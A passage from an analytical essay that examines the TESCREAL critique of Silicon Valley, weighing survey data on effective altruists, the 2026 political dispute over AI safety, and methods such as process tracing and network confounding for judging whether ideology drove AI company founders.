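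This is a substantial concession, but some of the four assumptions are much more common than others. Many people with no interest in posthumans think the mind is a physical system that a machine could in principle match. Investors who buy shares in chipmakers are betting that AI will matter a great deal. The hope that our descendants will spread through space belongs much more clearly to the bundle, but it has the least to do with whether a company should build AGI this year. The comparison with liberal democracy has a similar limit, since a shared belief in liberal democracy helps explain why Americans hold elections but not why they cut taxes in one year and raise them in another.

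Brennan mainly objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the participants' beliefs, and so treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting all the rest. An effective altruist can believe that advanced AI is dangerous without wanting to be enhanced or to live among posthumans. Effective altruists and Rationalists call refusing to follow an argument any further "getting off the crazy train", and they do it at different points. Some worry about AI but deny that a large population of worse-off people could be better than a smaller, happier one. Others work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets.

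Brennan does not say how many people hold each of these combinations, and admits that most of them would rather change the subject than explain how they chose where to stop. Still, a fixed creed would presumably specify where to stop. These people seem to share a set of arguments that each accepts up to a different point.

### Five camps and six beliefs

The label might cover others besides Yudkowsky and Andreessen. Some company leaders build AI while warning about it. Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) that several prominent figures in the field called for slower development in September 2026 because of catastrophic risks. Many effective altruists work on global health rather than AI. Singer says in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) that the movement has directed $1.4 billion to charities expected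 to save more than 340,000 lives. Torres says in a "TESCREAL FAQ" that some members of this camp care about neither AGI nor longtermism. Some transhumanists are left-wing, such as the sociologist James Hughes, who argues in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) that democratic governments should make enhancement technologies safe and available to everyone.

The table compares these camps on six propositions. A blank cell means that the position has no source, not that the answer is "no".

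| Camp | Superhuman AI is near | A posthuman future is desirable | Space should be settled | Far-future people dominate moral calculation | AI could well cause extinction | AI should be built now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who want a halt, such as Yudkowsky | Brennan: yes, people worried about AI generally expect it very soon | Brennan: yes, minds descended from ours should flourish | Brennan: yes | | Brennan: yes | Brennan: no, pause indefinitely |
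| Safety-minded company leaders | | | | | Scribner: they warn of catastrophic risks | Scribner: more slowly |
| Accelerationists such as Andreessen | Brennan: expects very fast, strange change | Brennan: yes, as for Yudkowsky | Brennan: yes | | | Brennan: yes, delay costs lives |
| Effective altruists working on global health | | | | Torres's FAQ: no, for those who care only about poverty | Singer: the danger deserves work, but AI can go well | |
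| Left-wing transhumanists such as Hughes | | Brennan: yes to enhancement, by the definition of transhumanism | | | | |

Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree, or nearly agree, in the first three columns and give opposite answers in the last. Transhumanism connects the most camps, since Hughes shares it with both men, but Hughes disagrees with Andreessen about what governments should do. The effective altruists who work only on poverty have little in common with any of them.

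Yudkowsky's career shows that these hopes do little to determine a person's position on AI policy. In 2000 he wanted to help bring about the Singularity, but he now wants AI research to stop because his view of the danger has changed. By Brennan's account, he still hopes that minds descended from ours will spread through space.

### Facts and utopias

Brennan goes further and claims that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, mainly about climate change. Ord puts the chance that it will cause human extinction at one in a thousand, which Brennan thinks would be enough for a longtermist to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they think other threats are more likely to kill everyone. In Brennan's view, whether people worry more about AI or the climate depends on whether they believe AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years,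 and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it".

That is true only if the risk is fairly high. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive today, the expected toll is 800 million deaths. Ord's figure for climate change implies eight million, not counting deaths from warming that stops short of human extinction. Someone who accepts both estimates has good reason to put AI first without being a longtermist.

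If the chance is instead one in a million, the expected toll among people now alive falls to 8,000, far fewer than malaria kills in a year. Adding the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's modest estimate raises the expected loss to 10¹⁰ lives, more than the world's population. At this level of risk, the case for making AI a priority depends on longtermism. Brennan replies that hardly anyone has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance, and that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon. If so, most of them could give up longtermism and still have reason to keep their jobs.

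At the end of the article, Brennan offers a different explanation, that the disagreement with Torres is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia ought to look like. Each explanation fits a different pair of opponents. Yudkowsky and Andreessen hope for similar things and disagree mainly about whether anyone can control AGI, which is a factual question. Torres and Yudkowsky agree more about what to do now, since Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. They disagree most deeply about what should come afterwards.

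If researchers found a reliable way to control AGI, Yudkowsky would lose his main reason for a pause, and he and Andreessen would have much less to argue about. Torres, who has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", would probably still object. The bundle claim groups people who would want the same future if they agreed about the risk, a similarity that a list of policy positions would miss.

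Torres and Yudkowsky also disagree about how to enforce a halt. Torres condemns Yudkowsky for accepting some risk of nuclear war. Brennan answers that Yudkowsky was describing an international treaty that would permit military strikes, and that governments have weighed such risks since 1945. Brennan also argues that the kind of moratorium Torres wants would need some threat of force behind it too. Anyone who wants a worldwide halt has to address this point, whatever they think about posthumans.

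### Which effective altruists does Torres mean?

In an FAQ that appeared at about the same time as Brennan's article, Torres answered part of Brennan's complaint. Torres denied ever claiming that everyone who identifies with a letter of the acronym is a TESCREAList. Some effective altruists care only about global poverty or animal welfare, Torres wrote, and "such individuals would not count as TESCREALists".

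This narrows the thesis by excluding the most obvious counterexamples, but it also makes the bundle claim harder to test. If Torres leaves out the effective altruists who reject the bundle's main beliefs, and does the same with the other six movements, the people who remain will agree because Torres selected them for agreeing. The claim is then about only some of the people in the seven movements, and its importance depends on how many of them there are and whether they run AI companies. That could still be enough for the origin claim, which requires only a few believers in influential positions.

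The exemption leaves mixed cases unresolved. Brennan's pandemic researcher, who works on existential risk and gives a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets, is not *entirely* concerned with poverty and may or may not be a longtermist. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the looser of Torres's two definitions, which requires only links to more than one movement.

Torres has since attacked the whole movement. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" that has done a great deal of harm. This doesn't strictly contradict the FAQ, because someone can condemn an organisation without attributing its leaders' beliefs to every member, as critics of churches often do. But readers of a piece with that title are unlikely to make an exception for the members who buy bed nets.

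### What effective altruists say in surveys

Effective altruists survey themselves often, so for this one movement there are figures on how far the beliefs go together.

The older figures give Torres some support, since many people evidently joined a movement about poverty and later came to care more about extinction. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reported that 42 per cent of effective altruists had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty and 54 per cent towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks, or roughly a quarter of all respondents in each case. More involved groups also tended to care less about poverty and more about longtermist causes, though Rethink Charity warned against inferring too strong a relationship.

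*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that support for work on AI risk and on animal welfare had risen steadily since the survey first asked about them, and that no other cause had gained support since 2022. Torres would expect the growing support for work on AI risk but not for animal welfare, since someone who wants better conditions for farmed chickens has no particular reason to want posthumans or space colonies.

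Most respondents also supported several causes at once. In the 2024 survey of about 1,850 people, at least half thought that every cause on the list should receive significant resources or more, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*. Mental health came last, with 19 per cent rating it at or near the top. Climate change divided people most, with more than a third putting it near the top and about as many saying it should get little or no funding.

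In another *EA Survey*, respondents divided an imaginary budget between causes. On average they gave 29.7 per cent to global health and development, 23.2 per cent to AI risks, 18.7 per cent to farm animals and 16.0 per cent to other existential risks. AI and the other existential risks together received 39.2 per cent, a large minority, and the most engaged members answered in much the same way. Compared with estimates of what the movement spent in 2019, respondents wanted less for global health and more for both AI and animals. The broad support for every cause in 2024 makes it unlikely that these averages hide two camps, one that cares only about AI and another that cares only about malaria.

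This survey comes closest to testing the bundle claim, because it covered ideas as well as causes. Answers about four ideas tended to correlate: the long-term future, bets with a low probability of a high impact, risk neutrality, and digital minds. They also predicted fairly well whether a respondent preferred longtermist causes. Bostrom's calculation with 10⁵² digital lives relies on all four ideas, so some effective altruists seem to have accepted this kind of reasoning as a package, while others have not. This is better evidence of a shared outlook than a list of who spoke at whose conference. But effective altruists differ from each other on this outlook, so it cannot be what makes someone an effective altruist.

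Other surveys also suggest that effective altruists need not be longtermists. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes the effective altruists it surveyed as seemingly lukewarm about longtermism. This description rests mainly on two questions, which asked whether they welcomed the movement's shift towards longtermist causes and whether those causes should be its primary focus.

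Torres's critique also fits the politics of effective altruists poorly. Torres regards longtermism as partly libertarian, but Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which about 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left. So many effective altruists now work on AI that the longtermists seem unlikely to be mostly among those who don't lean left, though Torres could argue that they are.

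The fear that AI could cause extinction is too common outside the movement to identify anyone as a TESCREAList. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these researchers, 68.3 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, yet 48 per cent of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. People therefore often feel both hope and fear about AI, including people who may never have heard of Extropianism. The general public is worried too. Forlini cites a 2026 *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

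### The public fight of 2026

In September 2026, soon after the calls for slower development, an X account named @DoWCTO posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner and Forlini both attribute the post to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

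Several officials made the same case in their own names. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military. Emil Michael, an under secretary in the same department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, included organisations linked to the movement in what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". An internal White House memo reportedly accused them of "putting shrimp over families", a complaint about their work on animal welfare.

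According to Forlini, the administration resisted regulation because it feared losing ground to China and because a slowdown might hurt the stock market. Trump told the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia that "the robots will not be taking over" and called the idea a hoax. The administration thus reached the same conclusion about speed as Andreessen, but for reasons that don't require any interest in transhumanism.

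Singer reports that The Economist put effective altruism on its cover in October and called it "this century's biggest idea". He also cites the magazine for the claim that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it. Singer says that he is not "an AI doomer" and believes that AI can go well. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) complains that the public judges the movement by its loudest minority. It says that many members, even some who work on AI safety, do not think AI will kill everyone. Olvera is an insider with a reputation to defend, but the range of priorities in the surveys also suggests this.

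Critics on the left disliked the movement for other reasons. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) argues that the movement's excesses are far worse than the "doomerism" that offends Trump. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published in the online magazine *AI Frontiers*, says that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI.

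The administration accuses effective altruists of trying to hold AI back, while Williams accuses them of being too attached to the industry to stop it. Both could be right about different people. An effective altruist who lobbies for strict regulation fits the first accusation, and one who trains models at Anthropic fits the second. If effective altruists alone can be this divided about AI, calling someone a TESCREAList gives little indication of what that person wants companies to do.

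The hostility between the camps does not refute the bundle claim, however. Catholics and Protestants fought each other for generations while agreeing about most of the Bible, and historians call both Christian. Historians could also group Yudkowsky and Andreessen under one ideology, provided that they didn't attribute every conflict to the beliefs the two share.

### From shared premises to building AGI

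The premises Brennan identifies do explain some of what these camps do. People who think AI will decide humanity's future, whether they are hopeful or afraid, have more reason to spend their careers on it than people who think it is just another kind of office software. Forlini writes that many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could greatly advance humanity and also do it great harm.

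But accepting the premises does not by itself lead someone to build AGI, since Yudkowsky accepts them and wants a halt. Builders need a further belief, such as that they can control the system or that someone more reckless will build it first if they don't. People can also want AI built quickly without relying on the premises, as the administration does because it worries about China and the stock market.

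Even so, shared premises could be an important cause. Smoking makes lung cancer much more likely and causes many cases, even though most smokers never get the disease and some people who get it have never smoked. Belief in a posthuman future might likewise make a person much more likely to start an AI company. Counting believers among the founders would not establish this, because many founders also knew each other, and friends can go into business together without sharing beliefs.

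## Telling a shared ideology from a social network

Much of the evidence for the TESCREAL critique consists of connections between people: who posted to which mailing list, who shared an office and who paid whom. In their 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, the left-wing transhumanist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh argued that Gebru and Torres were using such connections the way conspiracy theorists do. Their criticism raises a problem for anyone trying to show that an ideology, and not just a circle of friends, produced the AI companies.

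### The conspiracy objection

According to Hughes and Sennesh, Gebru and Torres portray Silicon Valley's elites and a global network of companies, universities and charities as backers of one toxic set of ideas, then "connect the dots" from those ideas to eugenics, racism and right-wing politics. Hughes and Sennesh write that this style of analysis has a long history and always misleads. Connections are easy to find in an industry whose leading figures live near each other and change jobs often, and a critic who expects a common purpose can read one into almost any connection.

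Hughes and Sennesh also object that the label treats varied ideas as a single thing. They quote the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who complained that it lets critics "thingify complex constellations of ideas" and then blame the whole group for one member's views. For instance, a critic might hold Bostrom's 1996 email against an effective altruist who was a child when he sent it.

Their remaining objection is that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive political wing, which Gebru and Torres ignore. Hughes has long belonged to one. *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), a post on the blog Amor Mundi, quotes his description of "technoprogressivism", whose followers often support a basic income and an end to compulsory work. Hughes traced these ideas to Condorcet, Thomas Paine and the utopian socialists, and thought that automation could free people from labour only if they acted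 collectively to ensure it. The blogger called the group a presumably more progressive "Robot Cult". Critics were therefore already calling transhumanists, including left-wing ones, a cult 14 years before the acronym existed.

Hughes and Sennesh accept some of the criticism of these philosophies and more of the criticism of the billionaires. They worry that condemning the ideas wholesale discourages the left from thinking about the future at all, just when people need to decide what to do about new technologies. They discussed the subject again in July 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times*, whose topics included what is wrong with the acronym and what could replace "bourgeois futurism".

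Hughes has a stake in this argument, since he used to run the World Transhumanist Association and founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with Bostrom in 2004. But his career also supports his point, because anyone who judged him by his connections would put him close to the centre of the bundle and be badly wrong about his politics.

### The replies

Gebru and Torres may group people loosely and unflatteringly, but they don't allege a secret plan, as a conspiracy theory would. People can share an ideology without coordinating. Victorian mill owners didn't have to meet in secret to agree about free trade. Much of what Gebru and Torres cite is public, and many of the overlaps are well documented.

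Torres (2026), in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, calls the comparison with conspiracy theories "risible". Torres describes TESCREAL as a claim about which ideologies produced the worldview now common in Silicon Valley. They add that Hughes and Sennesh wrote before Gebru and Torres had published or given a talk on the subject, and so relied on a handful of social media posts. That may explain some misreadings in 2023, but not why the two still objected to the acronym in 2025, more than a year after the *First Monday* paper came out.

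Torres also says that the seven communities are distinct, and offers a new rule that a TESCREAList must endorse a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that we ought to create one or more posthuman species. Torres notes that Gebru may not share this interpretation. The rule is a clear improvement on the 2023 definitions, because it makes membership depend on one stated belief. Knowing Bostrom is no longer enough to qualify someone, though it is a clue that they might hold the belief.

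The new rule is a weaker answer to the complaint about progressives. Torres says the bundle's core is a *libertarian* transhumanism, but a socialist can also want a posthuman future, as long as everyone gets the chance to become posthuman. If the rule includes such socialists, critics cannot infer from it that a TESCREAList dislikes regulation or wants power for billionaires. If Torres excludes them for their politics, then the group is defined by more than its desire for a posthuman future.

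Estimates of how many people hold the belief also differ. Torres writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and that many don't say so for the same reason that Torres has never announced a belief in a round Earth. One commenter under the article guessed 5 to 10 per cent of adults there, and under 20 per cent of technology employees. Neither offers a count. A survey could find out whether people who don't mention transhumanism believe in it, since people who never mention the shape of the Earth will readily say that it is round if asked.

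Torres links the other beliefs to transhumanism in a chain. A transhumanist in Silicon Valley probably believes in the Singularity, someone who believes in the Singularity probably accepts a future of space colonies and digital minds, and someone who accepts that future probably wants superintelligent AI to bring it about. Suppose "probably" means 80 per cent at each step. Then only about half of these transhumanists would hold all of the beliefs, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51. The beliefs would still tend to occur together, but you couldn't reliably infer from someone's transhumanism that they held all the others.

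Torres also addresses the accusation in the article *What if TESCREAL Is a Conspiracy*. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) refers journalists to that article for the "entanglements" between major figures at the AI companies and the movement. Hughes and Sennesh object mainly to what Gebru and Torres infer from such connections. Documenting more of them would answer a critic who said the connections were invented, but it doesn't make the inference any safer.

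Tracing ideas to their origins can be used against anyone, including Gebru and Torres. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that nearly everything they say about millenarianism echoes theological and ideological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. Gebru and Torres could still be right about Silicon Valley even if this is true.

### From influence to "cult"

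In 2026 several writers made stronger accusations. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* (Maréchal, 2026) describes the largest technology companies as "in thrall to an AI cult" that wants to automate away human labour and replace democracy with oligarchy. *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith* (Sammons, 2026), published in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, calls the movement a religion and "an ape of Catholicism". The humanist chaplain Greg Epstein told Religion News Service that the movement has more influence than most of the world's religions.

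The TESCREAL beliefs have clear parallels with religion. Torres lists immortality, a paradise without suffering and a heaven "in the literal heavens". Sammons adds that technology serves as the saviour and entropy as the great enemy. But these parallels concern what people believe, and ideological capture also depends on what they do because of their beliefs and whether they would give those beliefs up. Writers have also compared communism and environmentalism to religions, but this did not settle whether Marx was right about wages or ecologists about the climate.

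"Cult" is a more testable accusation, since it usually implies that members defer to a leader, avoid outsiders and suffer if they leave or dissent. Some insider accounts don't fit that description. Brennan told Religion News Service about regularly going to parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct". A group that enforced a doctrine would be unlikely to tolerate that much disagreement about the most important question it discusses. But the parties also suggest a small and rather closed social world, in which people who consider each other a danger to humanity still have the same friends.

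Maréchal's evidence is mostly about power. Maréchal reports that when SpaceX went public in June 2026, its pitch to investors depended heavily on the arrival of AGI or superintelligence. The company would have had reason to make that pitch whether its managers believed it or only wanted a higher share price. Maréchal also condemns Musk for spreading hate speech and destroying public health programmes abroad. This charge is serious, but it is weak evidence about the TESCREAL bundle, since many effective altruists raise money for public health programmes in poor countries.

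Wallens (2026) argues instead, in *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, that technology leaders' warnings about rogue AI conceal reactionary aims. Hughes and Sennesh's objection fits this claim better than it fits Gebru and Torres. A theory of hidden aims is hard to refute because both warnings and silence can be interpreted as concealment. Torres, unlike Wallens, treats the fear that a misaligned AI would spoil the posthuman future as a sincere part of what these people believe. If the fear is only a cover, it cannot also explain why they act as they do.

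Sammons concedes that most people described as TESCREALists dispute the label, but he thinks their statements and actions justify it. He begins by asking why AI executives work so hard to build something they say could end the world. This is a good question, but he answers it "in a word, TESCREAL", without considering any other answer.

### Four explanations

There are at least four explanations for what the founders of AI companies did.

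- **Ideology:** they acted on beliefs from the bundle and would have done something else without them.
- **Acquaintance:** they found partners, staff and money among people they already knew, and whatever philosophy the group shared had little effect.
- **Profit and competition:** they expected to make a fortune, or feared that a rival would make it first.
- **Independent agreement:** they looked at the same research and each concluded that very capable AI was coming.

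More than one of these can be true of the same company, and the mixture can change over time. Torres proposed such a change in November 2026, writing in *The Media Is Failing Us* that the companies began "not for profit" but to realise a techno-utopian vision, and that profit became significant after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. This version is easier to test than Torres's earlier ones because it gives a date for the change. Early losses alone would not confirm it, because companies that seek profit can also lose money for years. Drug companies, for example, often spend ten years and a great deal of money on a medicine before they can sell it.

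The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account "ignores many other strands in the history of AI". In response, Torres challenges Lazar to explain the race to build superintelligence exhaustively without mentioning all seven ideologies, which Torres says is impossible. Torres may be right, but an exhaustive explanation would have to include many other things, such as video games. Companies developed chips for them that turned out to be good at training neural networks, even though gamers weren't trying to bring about AGI. To show that an ideology was an important cause, a historian has to say what would have happened without it, for example whether the race would have started ten years later, with different companies, or not at all.

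### Why connections are weak evidence

Suppose a researcher maps every friendship among the founders and finds that friends usually hold the same views about AI. The founders may have chosen friends who already shared their views, a tendency called homophily, or they may have persuaded each other after becoming friends. The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2011) that researchers usually cannot distinguish these explanations from such a map.

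They start from the question parents ask children, "If your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too?" Someone who did might have been following the friend's example. The two might have become friends because they both enjoyed jumping off bridges. They might have met through a shared love of roller coasters, in which case a taste for thrills led to both the friendship and the jump. Or they might both have been on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapsed in 1940, when jumping was the safer choice. An observer who knows only that two friends jumped cannot tell which of these explanations is right.

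Each story has a counterpart in AI. Yudkowsky may have persuaded people that AGI was coming, and Altman has credited him with getting many of them interested in it. People who already hoped to live forever may have joined the Extropians' email list for that reason. A taste for mathematics and science fiction may have led the same people to both LessWrong and machine learning. And, as with the falling bridge, well-informed people may have seen that AI really was about to improve very quickly.

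Shalizi and Thomas found that researchers can tell whether friends influenced each other or were already alike only by making strong assumptions about how influence works, or by measuring the traits that affect both whom people befriend and what they do. Dates help a little. If a founder wrote about AGI before meeting any Rationalists, the idea did not come from meeting them. If the founder wrote about it only afterwards, the idea may have come from Rationalists, but it may also have come from a research result that was widely read that year.

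Another result in the paper is a bigger problem for the TESCREAL critique. Shalizi and Thomas simulated people who each had a fixed trait, tended to befriend others who shared it, and made a choice by copying their friends. The trait didn't favour either choice, but it became correlated with people's choices as they copied one another. Similarly, transhumanists might be unusually common at AI companies because one of them took a job at one and told friends about it. A survey would then find a strong association between transhumanism and AI work even if transhumanism gave nobody a reason to do that work.

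### Testing a causal story step by step

To explain a single event without a large sample for comparison, many historians and political scientists use process tracing. They break a causal story into steps and look for evidence of each one. For the origin claim, the steps would be that a founder met the ideas, accepted them, decided to start a company because of them, and made choices that someone without them would not have made. Mailing lists and conferences are evidence for the first step, but critics often go from there to the last without addressing the two in between.

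The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named several tests for such evidence in his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997). An explanation must pass a "hoop" test to remain possible, but passing does little to confirm it. A murder suspect who was abroad on the day is ruled out, for example, but having been in town proves very little because thousands of other people were there too. A "smoking gun" test can strongly support an explanation, but failing it doesn't rule the explanation out. Finding the suspect over the body with a smoking gun is strong evidence of guilt, but most murderers are never found like that.

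Some simple arithmetic shows how much difference this makes. All the numbers here are illustrative. Start with only two explanations, ideology and mere acquaintance, and consider them equally likely. After a piece of evidence turns up, the probability of ideology is

P = a ÷ (a + b),

where *a* is the chance of seeing that evidence if ideology is the true explanation, and *b* is the chance of seeing it if acquaintance is.

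Suppose a founder is equally likely to hold the ideology or just to have friends who do. Attending a conference on the Singularity might be 90 per cent likely for a believer and 80 per cent likely for someone who just had friends there. If the founder attended, the probability of ideology rises from 50 per cent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or 53 per cent. A choice against the company's commercial interest, made for a reason the ideology supplies, might be 40 per cent likely for a believer and 5 per cent likely for an acquaintance. If the founder made such a choice, the probability rises from 50 per cent to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.05), or 89 per cent.

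| Evidence about a founder | Chance under ideology | Chance under acquaintance | Probability of ideology if present | Probability of ideology if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the ideas before starting the company | 99% | 60% | 62% | 2% |
| Attended the conference | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Made a costly choice against commercial interest | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

Knowing the ideas beforehand is a hoop test, meaning a necessary condition that doesn't prove the case, because a founder who had never heard of them could hardly have acted on them. Making a sacrifice for the ideas is closer to a smoking gun, which is strong evidence of ideology. Conference attendance is weak evidence either way, although staying away would count against ideology more than attending would count for it.

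Collecting more weak evidence helps critics less when the pieces are not independent. Attendance at ten conferences would raise the probability to about 76 per cent if each were an independent piece of evidence, but a person who goes to one is likely to go to the next and see the same friends. If anyone who attends the first is certain to attend the other nine, whatever their reason for going, the other nine add nothing and the probability stays at 53 per cent, as it was after the first. A long list of entanglements among people who all met through one mailing list has the same weakness.

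The result for the costly choice depends heavily on the assumed 5 per cent chance that a company would make it without ideology. A company might give up some revenue to look responsible, hoping to attract staff or please regulators. If such motives made that chance 20 per cent, the choice would raise the probability of ideology only to 67 per cent. The result also depends on the starting probability. Using the original figures, a sceptic who began by giving ideology a 10 per cent chance would reach 47 per cent after the costly choice.

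Adding the other two explanations, profit and independent agreement, changes the result again. Each of the four now starts at 25 per cent. A founder motivated by profit would be unlikely to make the sacrifice, with a chance of perhaps 5 per cent. A founder who had simply studied the evidence and concluded that AI was dangerous would be about as likely to make it as a longtermist, so the chance under independent agreement is 40 per cent. After the sacrifice, ideology and independent agreement stand at 44 per cent each, and acquaintance and profit at under 6 per cent each. Sacrifices can show that people mean what they say, but not whether the belief came from an ideology or from the evidence.

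### How a community produces its beliefs

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how the AI safety community forms and spreads its beliefs. It appeared in the same issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper and covers four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

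They concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into a single "epistemic community", a network of people who share moral commitments and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. In their account, recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other. A student might discover AI safety on a forum, get career advice from people who read the same forum, win a prize that they judge, and then write research that the next student finds there. The community grew up mainly outside universities, but its members have since spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Silva, who draws on a 2023 version of the study, describes the community as dynamic but insular, with its own terminology and sources and overlapping networks of funders.

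Ahmed and colleagues provide better evidence than a list of acquaintances, because they identify ways the community could pass on beliefs and reward people for holding them. The forums both attract people who already worry about AI and persuade newcomers to worry, and the study doesn't separate these two effects. Economists also train their successors, judge each other for prizes and recommend each other for government jobs, so a comparison with economics or climate science would help to show whether AI safety is unusually closed.

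The study also concerns the people who research and discuss AI safety, not the executives who decide what to build. An insular community can influence executives by supplying their staff and vocabulary, but the executives may use both for their own purposes.

### Beliefs that turn out to be right

The early Rationalists and singularitarians expected rapid progress in AI when most researchers did not. An outsider could reasonably have suspected that the members of a small, close-knit group were convincing one another without good evidence. But AI did progress rapidly, and other people's forecasts moved towards theirs. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that the forecasters expected a score of about 13 per cent by the middle of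 2022, and that the best model reached about 50. The large survey by Grace and colleagues found that researchers in 2022 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and that in 2023 they gave the same chance by 2047.

A belief that proves correct is weak evidence of capture because people can arrive at it without the ideology. AI progress was fast, and people who had never heard of Extropianism also expected it to be. As an illustration, suppose that a captured founder is 95 per cent likely to expect fast progress, and a founder who simply follows the research is 80 per cent likely to. If the chance that a founder is captured starts at 50 per cent, learning that the founder expects fast progress raises it to only 54 per cent.

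Correctly forecasting fast AI progress doesn't rule out capture either. Some early believers may have been right for bad reasons, just as someone who predicts a recession every year will eventually get one. People who expected AGI may also have helped make the forecast come true by raising money, hiring researchers and building larger models, though no amount of money could have produced something impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine. And the forecast is only a small part of the TESCREAL bundle. Fast progress doesn't show that posthumans would be a good thing, or that 10⁵² possible people should outweigh the living.

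How people respond when they are wrong, or are told they are, would be better evidence of capture. Yudkowsky's reversal on building AI shows that even a central figure can change his mind about policy. Other evidence suggests that critics could lose funding. Carla Cremer, who reported on the PELTIV score, and Luke Kemp wrote in 2021 that senior scholars had urged them not to publish a paper criticising research on existential risk, for fear that funders linked to effective altruism would cut them off. They published it anyway. The following year the FTX Future Fund, a longtermist grant-maker, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates about AI. Dogmatic organisations don't usually do that, though a prize is less of a risk when the donor chooses the judges, and the fund collapsed along with FTX before the contest ended.

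For companies, the most useful records are those made in advance. A developer might announce which test results would make it stop training a model, get those results, and then loosen the rule and carry on. This would look like resistance to correction, but a developer with no ideology might do the same to keep its customers. Ideology would be a much better explanation if the developer carried on even though stopping would have saved it money.

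## What AI executives say they believe

Much of what the leaders of AI companies have said about the future resembles the TESCREAL bundle, but they also have something to gain by describing a wonderful or terrifying future. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that companies have made the promise of AGI "central to their sales pitch for investment". As long as AGI seems close, investors have a reason to pay for more data centres, and governments have an excuse not to regulate existing systems. AI Now thinks warnings of extinction help the companies in the same way, because a machine would have to be very powerful to destroy the world.

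AI Now also wrote that talk of AGI masks how shallow current models are. Recent progress has made that claim hard to defend, but the argument about marketing doesn't depend on it, since companies also advertise products that work.

Executives may also believe their own sales pitch. The best evidence of this is what they said in private, or before they had an AI company to promote. Denials need the same caution, because an executive may disown a movement once it becomes unpopular.

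### Elon Musk and Sam Altman

Musk has come close to calling himself a longtermist. Torres reported in Truthdig that in 2022 Musk described MacAskill's book on the subject as "a close match for my philosophy". He also retweeted a founding document of longtermism, Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, with the line "Likely the most important paper ever written". The remark about the book is better evidence of his views, because people often retweet posts without agreeing with every word.

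In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that every second of delay in settling space loses a vast number of potential lives, but that safety matters far more than speed. He estimates that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. The stars will burn for billions of years, so ten million years is less than one per cent of the time available. An executive who took this argument literally would not rush to build AGI.

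Musk has also said that what matters is "maximizing cumulative civilizational net happiness over time", which is close to the total Bostrom calculates. He founded Neuralink, which develops brain implants and aims to merge people's brains with AI. His words and projects therefore support longtermism and transhumanism. His hope of settling other planets overlaps with cosmism, but many people have wanted to go to Mars without sharing cosmism's aim of re-engineering space and time.

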